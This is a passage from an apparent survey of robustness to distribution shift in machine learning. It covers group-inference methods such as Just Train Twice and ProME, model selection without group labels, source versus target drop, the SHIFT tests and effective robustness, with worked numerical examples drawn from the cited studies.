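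Data mixing often has a different goal from Group DRO. *DoReMi* tries to lower the worst excess loss across domains, but other methods minimize average validation loss, which can leave one domain with poor results. The composition of the validation set then determines how much each domain counts. Chen and colleagues list poor transfer between validation sets among the field's main limitations, along with poor transfer between models and a lack of standard evaluations.

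Most of these methods define a domain by its source, so the data already comes with group labels. Labeling topic or dialect within a source would require software that can annotate pretraining text. When developers publish a mixture, testers can also use it to see how common each domain was in training.

### Methods that infer groups for classifiers

Several methods try to find the groups on which a classifier will fail. *Just Train Twice* first trains an ordinary model for a short time, then trains a second model that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. The reasoning is that a model that has learned a shortcut, such as treating negation as contradiction, will make most of its mistakes on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and these often belong to the rare groups. However, the first model also makes mistakes on mislabelled and unusually hard examples,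 so the second model gives those more weight too.

Other methods cluster examples by the model's internal representations and treat each cluster as a group. Environment inference looks for a way to split the training data so that a reference model's predictions behave inconsistently between the parts, then trains a new model to behave consistently across them.

*ProME*, published in August 2026, is a recent version of environment inference. It derives the groups from the model that it is training, instead of from a separate reference model. After a period of ordinary training, the method averages the internal representations of each class to get a "prototype". It then gives each example a margin:

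margin = similarity to the prototype of its own class − similarity to the prototype of the other class

Examples that contradict a shortcut should have low margins, because they look more like the wrong class. The method splits the training data at the median margin and continues training with a penalty for differences in loss between the halves. In one test, 68% of the examples in the low-margin half contradicted the shortcut, compared with 1% in the other half.

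In a second stage, the method replaces the last layer of several saved versions of the model and fits each new layer to validation data, weighting every group equally. It then keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 78.7%, against 72.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The earlier figures come from other papers with their own experimental settings, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

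The second stage depends on group labels, and a controlled comparison suggests that it can account for much of the final result. The researchers took the margins either from the model in training, which was the new way of inferring groups, or from a fixed reference model. Before they replaced the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the model's own margins and 69.0% with the reference model's. After they replaced it using labelled validation data, the figures were 90.3% and 90.6%, so the new method no longer had an advantage.

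### The labels that these methods still need

Papers often describe such methods as working without group labels, which usually means without group labels in the training data. A table in *ProME* sorts existing methods by the labels they use and shows how much these vary. One of the methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a model in the ordinary way and then refits only its last layer on group-balanced data.

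| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | To weight the groups | Usually, to choose the model |
| *Just Train Twice* and environment inference (EIIL) | None | To choose the model |
| DFR and *ProME* | None | To fit the last layer and choose the model |
| XRM, which infers groups and then applies Group DRO | None | None |

Labelling only the validation data still takes much less work than labelling the training data. In the WILDS version of CivilComments, the validation set has 45,180 comments, about a sixth as many as the training set. But this only helps when someone knows which groups to label.

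Group labels matter when developers choose which version of a model to keep, because versions trained with different settings or for different lengths of time can have similar average accuracy but very different accuracy on the worst group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which worst-group accuracy fell by more than 20 points when researchers chose a model by its average validation accuracy.

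Yang and colleagues compared rules for choosing a model in SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models. The best rule without group labels was to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, where the classes might be toxic and non-toxic comments. On six datasets, this rule gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the best available choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. On CivilComments, the gaps were 3.2 and 13.7 points.

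The rule probably works because the worst group often lies within the class where the model is least accurate. In CivilComments, rare toxic comments account for much of the failure after ordinary training. If a model did equally badly on one dialect in every class, accuracy by class wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some methods lose their advantage over ordinary training when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. *Just Train Twice* had an average worst-group accuracy of 60.1% across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. It did much worse than ordinary training on CivilComments, at 51.0% versus 63.2%. Group DRO can still run without group labels by treating each class as a group. It then reached 64.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained using group labels.

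Even when a method uses no group labels in training or validation, researchers need them in the test data to show that it worked, because the groups the method inferred may not be the ones people care about.

### Which shifts the methods help with

Yang and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of subpopulation shift are easier to correct than others. They treat each input as a combination of c, the content that determines the correct answer, and a, an attribute such as a background or a demographic mention. The probability of answer y can then be written as

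P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor should stay the same between training and testing. The second can mislead a model when an attribute is associated with an answer in the training data, and the third when some answers are more common than others. From this they derive four types of shift:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with an answer in training but not in testing, as when most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background.
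- In attribute imbalance, some attributes are rare in training, such as mentions of a small religious group.
- In class imbalance, some answers are rare in training, such as "toxic".
- In attribute generalization, some attributes are missing from training altogether, which makes it a form of domain generalization.

Without group labels in training or validation, existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They made little difference for attribute imbalance and tended to worsen results for attribute generalization. A dataset can have more than one of these shifts, and Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as having both attribute and class imbalance. This fits the WILDS finding that balancing the classes produced nearly all of the gain.

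To find out why the types of shift differ, they split each model into its last layer, which makes the decision, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. They then balanced the training data for one part at a time. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for class imbalance, but did not raise it for attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the representation raised it by 1.1 points for attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it for the other types. Neither helped with attribute generalization.

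These results suggest that an ordinary model often already represents the information it needs about a rare group but gives it the wrong weight in the final decision. In that case, refitting the last layer corrects the problem and takes little compute. When the training data contains no examples with some attribute, the representation may be inadequate, and reweighting can't fix that. More varied pretraining may help. In tests on images, models pretrained on larger and more diverse datasets had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

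### The cost to other measures

Raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy. On CivilComments, Group DRO reduced the average from 92.2% to 89.9%, or about 3,100 more mistakes on the test set.

Yang and colleagues found a larger conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher average accuracy when all groups were weighted equally, but they tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

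For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. One model catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 18 harmless comments. Its accuracy is 60% on toxic comments and 98% on harmless ones, and its precision is 60/78, or 77%. A second model, which flags comments more readily, catches 85 toxic comments and wrongly flags 135 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 85% on both groups. Its worst-group accuracy is 25 points higher than the first model's, but its precision is only 85/220, or 39%.

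The second model may be preferable if a moderator reads each flagged comment, and the first if the website deletes flagged comments automatically. Readers can't weigh this choice if a tester reports only worst-group accuracy, so it makes sense to report precision too.

### Choosing which groups to collect more data for

Developers can also change the training data. The usual advice is to collect examples until all groups are the same size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan and colleagues asked whether equal sizes are the only good choice and whether moving towards them is the fastest way to improve.

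They began with a mathematical model that has two possible answers and one other binary attribute, which gives four groups. Each group's features follow a normal distribution, and the classifier is the best linear one for the training mixture. From the groups' shares of the training data, they calculated the accuracy on each group and the equal-weight average for 49³ (about 118,000) mixtures. With groups of equal size, the average was 92.1%. A tenth of all the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, including some with very unequal groups.

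The researchers then calculated how a small change in the mixture would affect the average. This gives the direction of fastest improvement from any starting point. That direction often pointed towards equal groups. It differed most from the direction towards equal groups when nearly all the training examples had the same correct answer.

Pan and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning models on three image datasets and a subset of CivilComments. They trained on 343 mixtures of each dataset and confirmed that many unequal mixtures did about as well as the equal one, and some did better. In a second experiment, they changed the mixture step by step, and accuracy improved faster when they followed the calculated direction than when they moved towards equality. But they chose starting points where the theory predicted a substantial difference, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer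 would benefit.

The calculation can also guide resampling when a developer can't collect new data. In one set of artificially composed bird photographs, repeating examples until the groups were equal in size left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, about the same as with the original data. Repeating examples to match a mixture found with the calculated direction raised worst-group accuracy to 54.1%.

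The method needs an estimate of how easily a model can distinguish each attribute, and noisy data can make that estimate inaccurate. The calculation also becomes much harder as the number of attributes grows, and the main experiments used only four groups, while CivilComments has 16 overlapping ones. The method optimizes the equal-weight average. Worst-group accuracy also improved in the experiments, but the researchers have no general proof that it will. A developer would also need group labels, first to measure each group's size and then to identify new examples of the groups that need more data.

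## How to separate the effect of a shift from other causes

A robust model may still score 90% on data like its training data and only 75% on new data if the new data is harder. Even a model trained on the new data might score 75%. To find out how much of the drop the shift caused, a tester has to estimate what the score on the new data would have been without a shift. Researchers do this by training another model on the new data or by comparing many models on the same two tests.

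### Five in-distribution comparisons

Koh and colleagues measure the effect of a shift as the difference between an in-distribution score and an out-of-distribution score. They argue that both scores should come from the same test data. For example, one of their datasets tests models on finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, with training photographs from Europe and test photographs from North America. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together, and planting density varies between regions. If the North American fields are denser, a model will do worse on them than on European fields whether it was trained in Europe or North America.

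Training a second model on the new data takes labelled examples that testers often don't have. Koh and colleagues therefore describe five ways to obtain the in-distribution score.

| Comparison | What the model trains on | What it is tested on | Same test data for both scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New data only, ideally as much as the original training set | The shifted test set | Yes |
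| Mixed-to-test | A mixture of original and new data | The shifted test set | Yes |
| Train-to-train | The original training set | Held-out examples from the training distribution | No |
| Average | The original training set | All groups together, for comparison with the worst group | No |
| Random split | A random part of all the data | Another random part | No |

The test-to-test comparison is the most direct, but Koh and colleagues couldn't use it for any of the ten official datasets, because the original training set takes up most of the available data. If the second model has much less training data than the first, its score will be too low and the effect of the shift will look too small. This may have happened in their comparison of Amazon product categories.

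Mixed-to-test needs less new data. The tester replaces some of the original training examples with new ones, keeping the training set about the same size, and sets aside enough new examples for the test. On the wheat photographs, a model trained on the mixture scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on the original data. Differences in planting density can't explain this gap, because both models were tested on the same photographs. The comparison may underestimate the effect of the shift, since the model trained on the mixture has to fit both kinds of data instead of only the new kind.

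Training a model on both kinds of data can also show whether one model can do well on both. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types, but left it out of WILDS partly because no model they trained did well on all the cell types, even with training data from each. A drop in performance on a new cell type might therefore reflect the limits of the model and its inputs rather than the shift.

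Train-to-train takes the least work, because it reuses the original model and needs no new training data. It works well when domains are randomly assigned to training and testing, as with the code repositories in Py150, since the two sets should then be about equally hard. In other cases it can overstate or understate the effect of the shift. For example, Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognize objects in driving photographs taken at all times of day. It scored 87.1% on similar photographs and 89.7% on a test set with no daytime photographs. A model trained only on non-daytime photographs might have scored higher still, so the shift may have lowered accuracy even though the score rose.

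The choice of comparison can change the result substantially. In the satellite image dataset, the drop of almost 37 points for Africa was a train-to-train gap. Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture that included later images. Its accuracy for the worst region on the later test images was 48.6%, 16.3 points higher than the original model's. If the worst region was still Africa, the measured effect of the shift is less than half of the 37-point drop, and much of the rest probably reflects harder images.

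The 36-point gap in CivilComments and the 18-point gap in Amazon reviews both come from the average comparison. This method requires group labels but no extra training data, so it is practical when each group is too small to train on. But it doesn't account for some groups being harder than others, so on its own it measures a disparity, not the effect of a shift.

For a random split, the tester pools the original and new data, shuffles them, and divides them again into training and test sets. Koh and colleagues used this split for a dataset of molecules to match earlier research. The shuffled test set contains both kinds of data, so it may be easier or harder than the shifted test set.

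In all these comparisons, Koh and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best on shifted validation data. The in-distribution scores are therefore slightly lower than they could have been, and the reported gaps are slightly too small.

### Training on the worst-served groups

In the New York stop-and-frisk records, training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not improve weapon predictions for that group. Koh and colleagues ran this test-to-test comparison and another for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision (the share of flagged pedestrians who had a weapon). Their model was a logistic regression on what the officer could observe before the stop, trained on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested on stops from 2011 and 2012.

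To make each comparison fair, Koh and colleagues trained one model on a single group and another on all pedestrians, using the same number of stops for both. Each model was trained on 155,929 stops in the comparison for Black pedestrians and 69,129 in the comparison for the Bronx.

| Test group | Precision after training on all pedestrians | Precision after training on that group only |
|---|---|---|
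| Black pedestrians | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| The Bronx | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Training only on data from the Bronx didn't help either, and precision there stayed far below Manhattan's 22.4%. Koh and colleagues concluded that methods such as Group DRO were unlikely to help and did not try them. They suggested that better predictions might require information that the records don't contain.

Differences in how often each group had weapons may also explain part of the disparity. Koh and colleagues cite a finding that Black pedestrians stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were one-fifth as likely to have one as white pedestrians. Suppose a model catches 60% of weapons and wrongly flags 10% of unarmed people in both groups. If 10% of the people stopped in one group have a weapon, precision is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If 2% do in the other group, precision is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.098), or about 11%. The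 model recognizes weapons equally well in both groups, but its precision is lower in the second because a smaller share of the people the police stopped had weapons, and more training data from that group wouldn't change that share.

### Source drop and target drop

Test-to-test and train-to-train comparisons answer different questions, and it can be useful to report both. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give names to the quantities involved. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain, and ST the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

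source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The source drop is the gap in a train-to-train comparison, and the target drop is the gap in a test-to-test comparison. The last term, SS − TT, is the in-domain difference. It is positive when the target domain is harder, and it doesn't depend on how well a model transfers between domains.

The two drops can have opposite signs. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three domains, A, B and C. Models trained and tested on the same domain score 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

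| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 |

The source drop alone doesn't distinguish the first two rows, since it is 15 points in both. But in the second row, the model does better on domain C than a model trained on C does, so there is little reason to blame the shift. In the third row, the score rises by 15 points because A is easy, which hides a 5-point loss from training on a different domain.

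To measure both drops, Calderon and colleagues assembled datasets for seven language tasks, each with five or six domains that had enough labelled data to serve as either source or target. They tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts. When every domain takes both roles, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because the differences in in-domain performance cancel out. The choice of measure therefore matters most when a study covers only a few shifts, especially if the researchers picked hard test sets.

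For fine-tuned models, the average drop varied widely by task. With the large version of RoBERTa, it was 0.3 points for question answering, 1.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 3.0 for classifying reviews as favourable or not, and 23.9 for identifying opinions about particular aspects of a product or service.

Individual source drops mostly reflected the difficulty of the target domain. The in-domain difference accounted for between 75% and 96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops in five of the seven tasks, and for 34% and 27% in the two tasks about opinions. It accounted for much less of the variation in target drops, between 2% and 60%. Each drop shares a term with the in-domain difference, so some relationship is built into the definitions of both.

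Calderon and colleagues also measured how different each pair of domains was by comparing their word frequencies. On the review task, this distance correlated more strongly with the target drop (0.73) than with the source drop (0.43). In several other tasks both correlations were weak, so word frequencies do not reliably predict either drop.

Prompted models gave the clearest example of a misleading source drop. For these models, the source domain is the domain of the worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a source drop of up to 10.0 points on the review task, but its largest target drop was 0.0. In the three domains tested, it never did noticeably worse with examples from another domain than with examples from the domain it was tested on. This result applies only to the choice of prompt examples, because GPT-3.5's pretraining data was the same throughout.

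Calderon and colleagues recommend the target drop if a study can report only one measure. However, measuring it requires a labelled training set from the target domain, and a developer who had one would often just train on it. Benchmark designers can make the measurement possible by collecting enough data in every domain. Someone who has already deployed a model may only be able to measure the source drop.

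### Changed inputs and changed answers

A tester may know how much a score fell but not why. The new data might contain more of the inputs on which the model already did poorly, which is a case of the covariate shift described earlier. Or the correct answers to similar inputs might have changed, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls an outcome shift. The paper introduces a set of statistical tests called SHIFT to distinguish the two kinds of shift.

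Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss on inputs like x in the original data, and Z₁(x) its average loss on such inputs in the new data. Write E₀ for an average over the original inputs and E₁ for an average over the new ones. The change in average loss is then

E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first term on the right changes the inputs but keeps the original loss on each kind of input, so it measures the effect of covariate shift. The second keeps the new inputs and changes the loss on them, so it measures the effect of outcome shift.

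For example, suppose a toxicity classifier is wrong on 5% of comments without slang and 20% of comments with slang, and 20% of the original comments contain slang. Its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In the new data, half of the comments contain slang, and the error rate on those has risen to 30% because some words have changed meaning. The overall error rate is now 17.5%. With the new mixture and the old error rates, it would have been 12.5%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the increase and outcome shift for the other 5.

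This calculation doesn't show whether a model trained on the new data would do better. Slang may be hard for any model, in which case the 4.5 points reflect a harder test. An outcome shift could be a new pattern that a model could learn, or just noisier labels. SHIFT and the target drop therefore complement each other. The calculation also requires original examples that resemble the new ones, because Z₀ can't be estimated for the new inputs without them. It therefore suits subpopulation shift better than domains unlike anything in the original data.

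SHIFT applies this calculation to subgroups of the data. The tester first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, such as 5% of the data, and the largest acceptable increase in loss. The first stage has two steps:

1. On one part of the data, software searches for a subgroup whose loss has increased by more than the limit, separately for covariate shift and outcome shift.
2. On the rest of the data, a statistical test checks whether the increase in that subgroup is real.

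If the test finds such a subgroup, a second stage checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the increase. A variable remains a candidate if this stage can't rule it out. Remaining a candidate is weak evidence when there is little data, because few variables will then be ruled out.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital soon after discharge. The model was trained at an academic hospital, and its accuracy was 6.1% lower at a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. For one subgroup, which made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients, accuracy was 15.4% lower. Both types of shift pointed to the same variable, the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that this variable had been extracted differently at the two hospitals, so part of the apparent difference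 between patients was a data processing error. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

In a second case, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. SHIFT found a subgroup with an outcome shift that demographic variables could explain. The researchers used those variables to update the model for that subgroup only. This raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with public insurance above a random person without it, from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining the model for everyone raised it to 73.0%. The intervals around the last two figures overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

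Another experiment with SHIFT used CivilComments, treating comments that mention women as the new data and all other comments as the original data. A fine-tuned classifier was only 1.3% less accurate on the comments that mention women. But SHIFT found strong evidence (p = 0.00 after rounding) that covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5% in some subgroup with at least 5% of the comments. Within that subgroup, the comments that mention women discussed politics, race and identity more often than the other comments did. SHIFT found no evidence of an outcome shift (p = 0.83).

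That second result doesn't rule out an outcome shift. In a simulation where the correct answers had changed for one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs. Two existing tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

### Effective robustness

Test-to-test comparisons and SHIFT both need labelled data from the new distribution, and test-to-test comparisons need enough of it to train a model. The only data needed for the approach that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* is a test set, but the approach requires many models. They evaluated 204 image classifiers on the standard ImageNet test set and on several shifted ones.

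Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues therefore measured the difference between a model's accuracy on the shifted test and the accuracy predicted from its standard test score, which they called effective robustness.

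The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models, which had no training intended to make them robust and no training data beyond the standard ImageNet set. Before fitting the line, the researchers converted each accuracy x to its logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The ratio inside the logarithm is the odds of a right answer. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%, which makes sense because the first halves the number of errors. Taori and colleagues found that the points lay closest to a straight line on this scale. If the line has slope w and intercept b, the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy is

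β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

where expit converts a logit back to an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

For example, suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The line predicts a logit of 0.886 on the shifted test, or 70.8% accuracy. If the model actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is +4.2 points.

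This method accounts for a harder test without training on the new data. Because all the models share the same shifted test, a harder test lowers the whole line. But the result only compares models with one another, so a model exactly on the line has an effective robustness of zero even if it scores 20 points lower on the shifted test.

Taori and colleagues used human accuracy as one check on whether harder images had caused a drop in model accuracy. One of their shifted tests was ImageNetV2, which was collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. People are about equally accurate on both, but every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2.

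Most methods intended to make models robust had an effective robustness close to zero on natural shifts. Among models not used to fit the line, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy on artificially corrupted images, and −0.05 with accuracy on images deliberately altered to fool a model. Training on much more data helped some models slightly. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but a model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

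High effective robustness doesn't always make a model more useful. In one test, models had to classify several similar frames of a video correctly. Models trained to resist deliberate alterations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But they were less accurate in general, and among models of one common design, accuracy on the shifted test was on average 8.5 points lower than without this training. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and recommend looking for an improvement in both effective and relative robustness.

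The method also works only if the line fits well. On ImageNet-A, which contains only images that one model had misclassified, less accurate models scored close to chance. Among more accurate models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by at least 8 points for each additional point on the standard test. A single straight line fitted to all these models would have made some look robust and others fragile just because of how researchers had chosen the images.

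### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness requires an in-distribution test, but models trained on different data don't share one. In the example above, the model scored 80% on the reference test. Suppose it scores 88% on a different reference test that has the same line but is more similar to its training data. Its predicted accuracy on the shifted test is then 81.6%, so the same 75% accuracy on that test gives an effective robustness of −6.6 points instead of +4.2.

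*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens in practice. It compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images. The YFCC models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference test came from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the shifted test, which the model can easily exceed.

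Their solution is to use a reference test for each training distribution and predict the shifted accuracy from all of them together. With two reference tests, on which a model scores x and y, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

The fit is now a plane instead of a line. If both weights in the example were 0.5 and the intercept were still −0.5, scores of 80% and 88% would give a prediction of 76.7%, and the model's effective robustness would be −1.7 points. In practice, researchers estimate the weights from many models. Shi and colleagues included models trained on mixtures of the two datasets so that the plane would not favour models trained on either one.

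Most of the apparent differences disappeared when the researchers used two reference tests. They averaged effective robustness over four shifted tests and repeated the comparison with LAION, another collection of captioned images.

| Models | ImageNet as the only reference test | Two reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | +2.6 points | +0.8 points |
| Trained on LAION | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |

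An equation that uses two reference tests as predictors will always fit the models used to estimate it at least as well as an equation that uses one, so a better test is how well it predicts the scores of other models. The equation with two usually predicted those scores more accurately. For a set of models that another group had trained on LAION, adding the second reference test reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. Exceptions included a set of YFCC models, for which two reference tests predicted accuracy on sketches less well than one.

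Despite these results, a model trained on varied data such as LAION may still be much more accurate on drawings than a model trained on ImageNet. Researchers who use the second reference test count that advantage as better performance on data like the model's training data, not as an unusual ability to handle unfamiliar data. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify drawings, but it does matter for predicting how the model will do on data that resembles neither collection.

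Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing all of every model's training data. Without that knowledge, nobody can choose the right reference tests, so the method doesn't directly apply to models with private training data. It also assumes that the reference distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, which is doubtful for models trained on a large part of the web. Each additional training dataset requires another reference test and more models to fit the equation. Shi and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left language models to later work.

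### Whether robustness on one test predicts robustness on another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model's good result on one shifted test implies good results on others, after accounting for in-distribution accuracy. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 and four sizes of OPT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used at most 128 training examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions.

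At several points during fine-tuning, the researchers measured accuracy on the in-distribution test and seven out-of-distribution tests. They then predicted each out-of-distribution accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. This is much like effective robustness, except that it compares stages of one model's fine-tuning instead of different models. Finally, they calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of out-of-distribution tests. A positive correlation means that when a model did better than expected on one test, it tended to do so on the other.

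Robustness on one shifted test did not reliably predict robustness on another. Some pairs of tests had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative correlation for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and neither training dataset gave clearly stronger correlations than the other.

The accuracy figures show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of test. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models were both very accurate on SNLI itself.

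| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (sentences with similar words but different meanings) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A tester who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT was much more robust, while one who used only PAWS would conclude the opposite. Guessing on PAWS would give 50%, so OPT learned nothing from SNLI that helped it there, even though it did well on MultiNLI.

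The study covers only one task and models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Each result comes from three training runs with few examples, so some of the variation between correlations may be noise. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. They found no sign that the models had memorized the answers, but the checks were mostly inconclusive. If one model had seen PAWS and another had not, the difference in their scores would be partly due to their training data.

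## Whether common tests are out of distribution for language models

A test is out of distribution only relative to particular training data. Shi and colleagues could choose suitable reference tests because they knew what each of their image models had been trained on. Researchers often call a language model test out-of-distribution for weaker reasons, such as an unusual writing style or a source that differs from the fine-tuning data. The model's pretraining data may still include plenty of similar text.

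### Out of distribution relative to what

By the standard definition, test data is out of distribution if its distribution differs in any way from that of the training data, which covers almost any test. A corpus with 90% news and a test set with 89% news have different distributions, but nobody would expect the difference to matter. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize this definition and propose four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

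Whether a test is out of distribution for a language model also depends on which training data the test is compared with. Suppose a developer takes a model pretrained on web text, fine-tunes it on modern film reviews and puts a few product reviews in the prompt as examples. The developer then tests it on film reviews rewritten in Shakespearean English.

| Compared with | What it contains | Is the test out of distribution? |
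|---|---|---|
| The pretraining corpus | Web text, probably including both Shakespeare and film reviews | Only the combination is likely to be rare |
| The fine-tuning data | Modern film reviews | Yes, in style |
| The examples in the prompt | Modern product reviews | Yes, in style and topic |

The developer can check the last two rows by reading the data. The first row is usually the hardest to check, and it matters most for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task.

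### Choosing datasets relative to a fine-tuning set

BOSS, a 2023 benchmark, contains five language tasks and twenty groups of samples, according to the survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). Each task has one dataset that counts as in-distribution and three shifted ones (Kumar and Mishra, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). Models that do better on the in-distribution data also tend to do better on the shifted data.

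This design works for a model that researchers fine-tune on the in-distribution dataset, because they know the other three come from other sources. The drop in score is a source drop, so it still includes any difference in difficulty between the datasets. For a model that researchers only prompt, the "in-distribution" dataset is just another dataset. The pretraining corpus could even contain more text like the shifted datasets than like the in-distribution one.

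A shift relative to the fine-tuning data doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 commonly used pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers on robustness. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 of the pairs, at least one model was more than 90% accurate on the standard test and lost no more than 3% on the out-of-distribution test. They conclude that these pairs are no longer useful for studying robustness in fine-tuned models.

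Many other pairs still showed large drops, including almost all those for checking claims against evidence and recognizing paraphrases. On one set of deliberately difficult paraphrases, the best model was 50.9% accurate, 42.2 points below its score on the standard test. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers state which type of shift they are testing, because difficult examples may not represent an ordinary change of genre or source.

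The 14 pairs may have shown no drop either because pretraining included a lot of text like the test data or because the models learned something general enough to work on unfamiliar text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it varied the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues did check one prompted model, Mistral-7B. According to the developer's release information, its instruction data contained no standard training sets for these tasks, but this doesn't cover the pretraining corpus.

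### Rewriting sentences in unusual styles

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of trustworthiness tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a test that rewrites sentences from film reviews and asks the model whether each is positive or negative. According to Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), whose platform *aiXamine* runs this test on many models, software makes ten versions of each sentence. One version has misspellings and extra spaces, and another replaces individual words with Shakespearean ones. The other eight paraphrase the whole sentence in the style of the Bible, Romantic poetry, Shakespeare or tweets, with a milder and a stronger version of each. The score is the share of rewritten sentences that the model classifies correctly.

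Testers can compare a model's accuracy on each rewritten sentence and its original, which removes most differences in topic, as in the tests of dialect. The comparison can show that a model is sensitive to style, but not that the style is new to it. Deniz and colleagues describe these styles as outside the distribution of the data used to train and fine-tune models. That seems doubtful for models trained on web text, since the Bible, Shakespeare and tweets are all common online. Film reviews in the style of the Bible are presumably rare, though, so that combination may be new.

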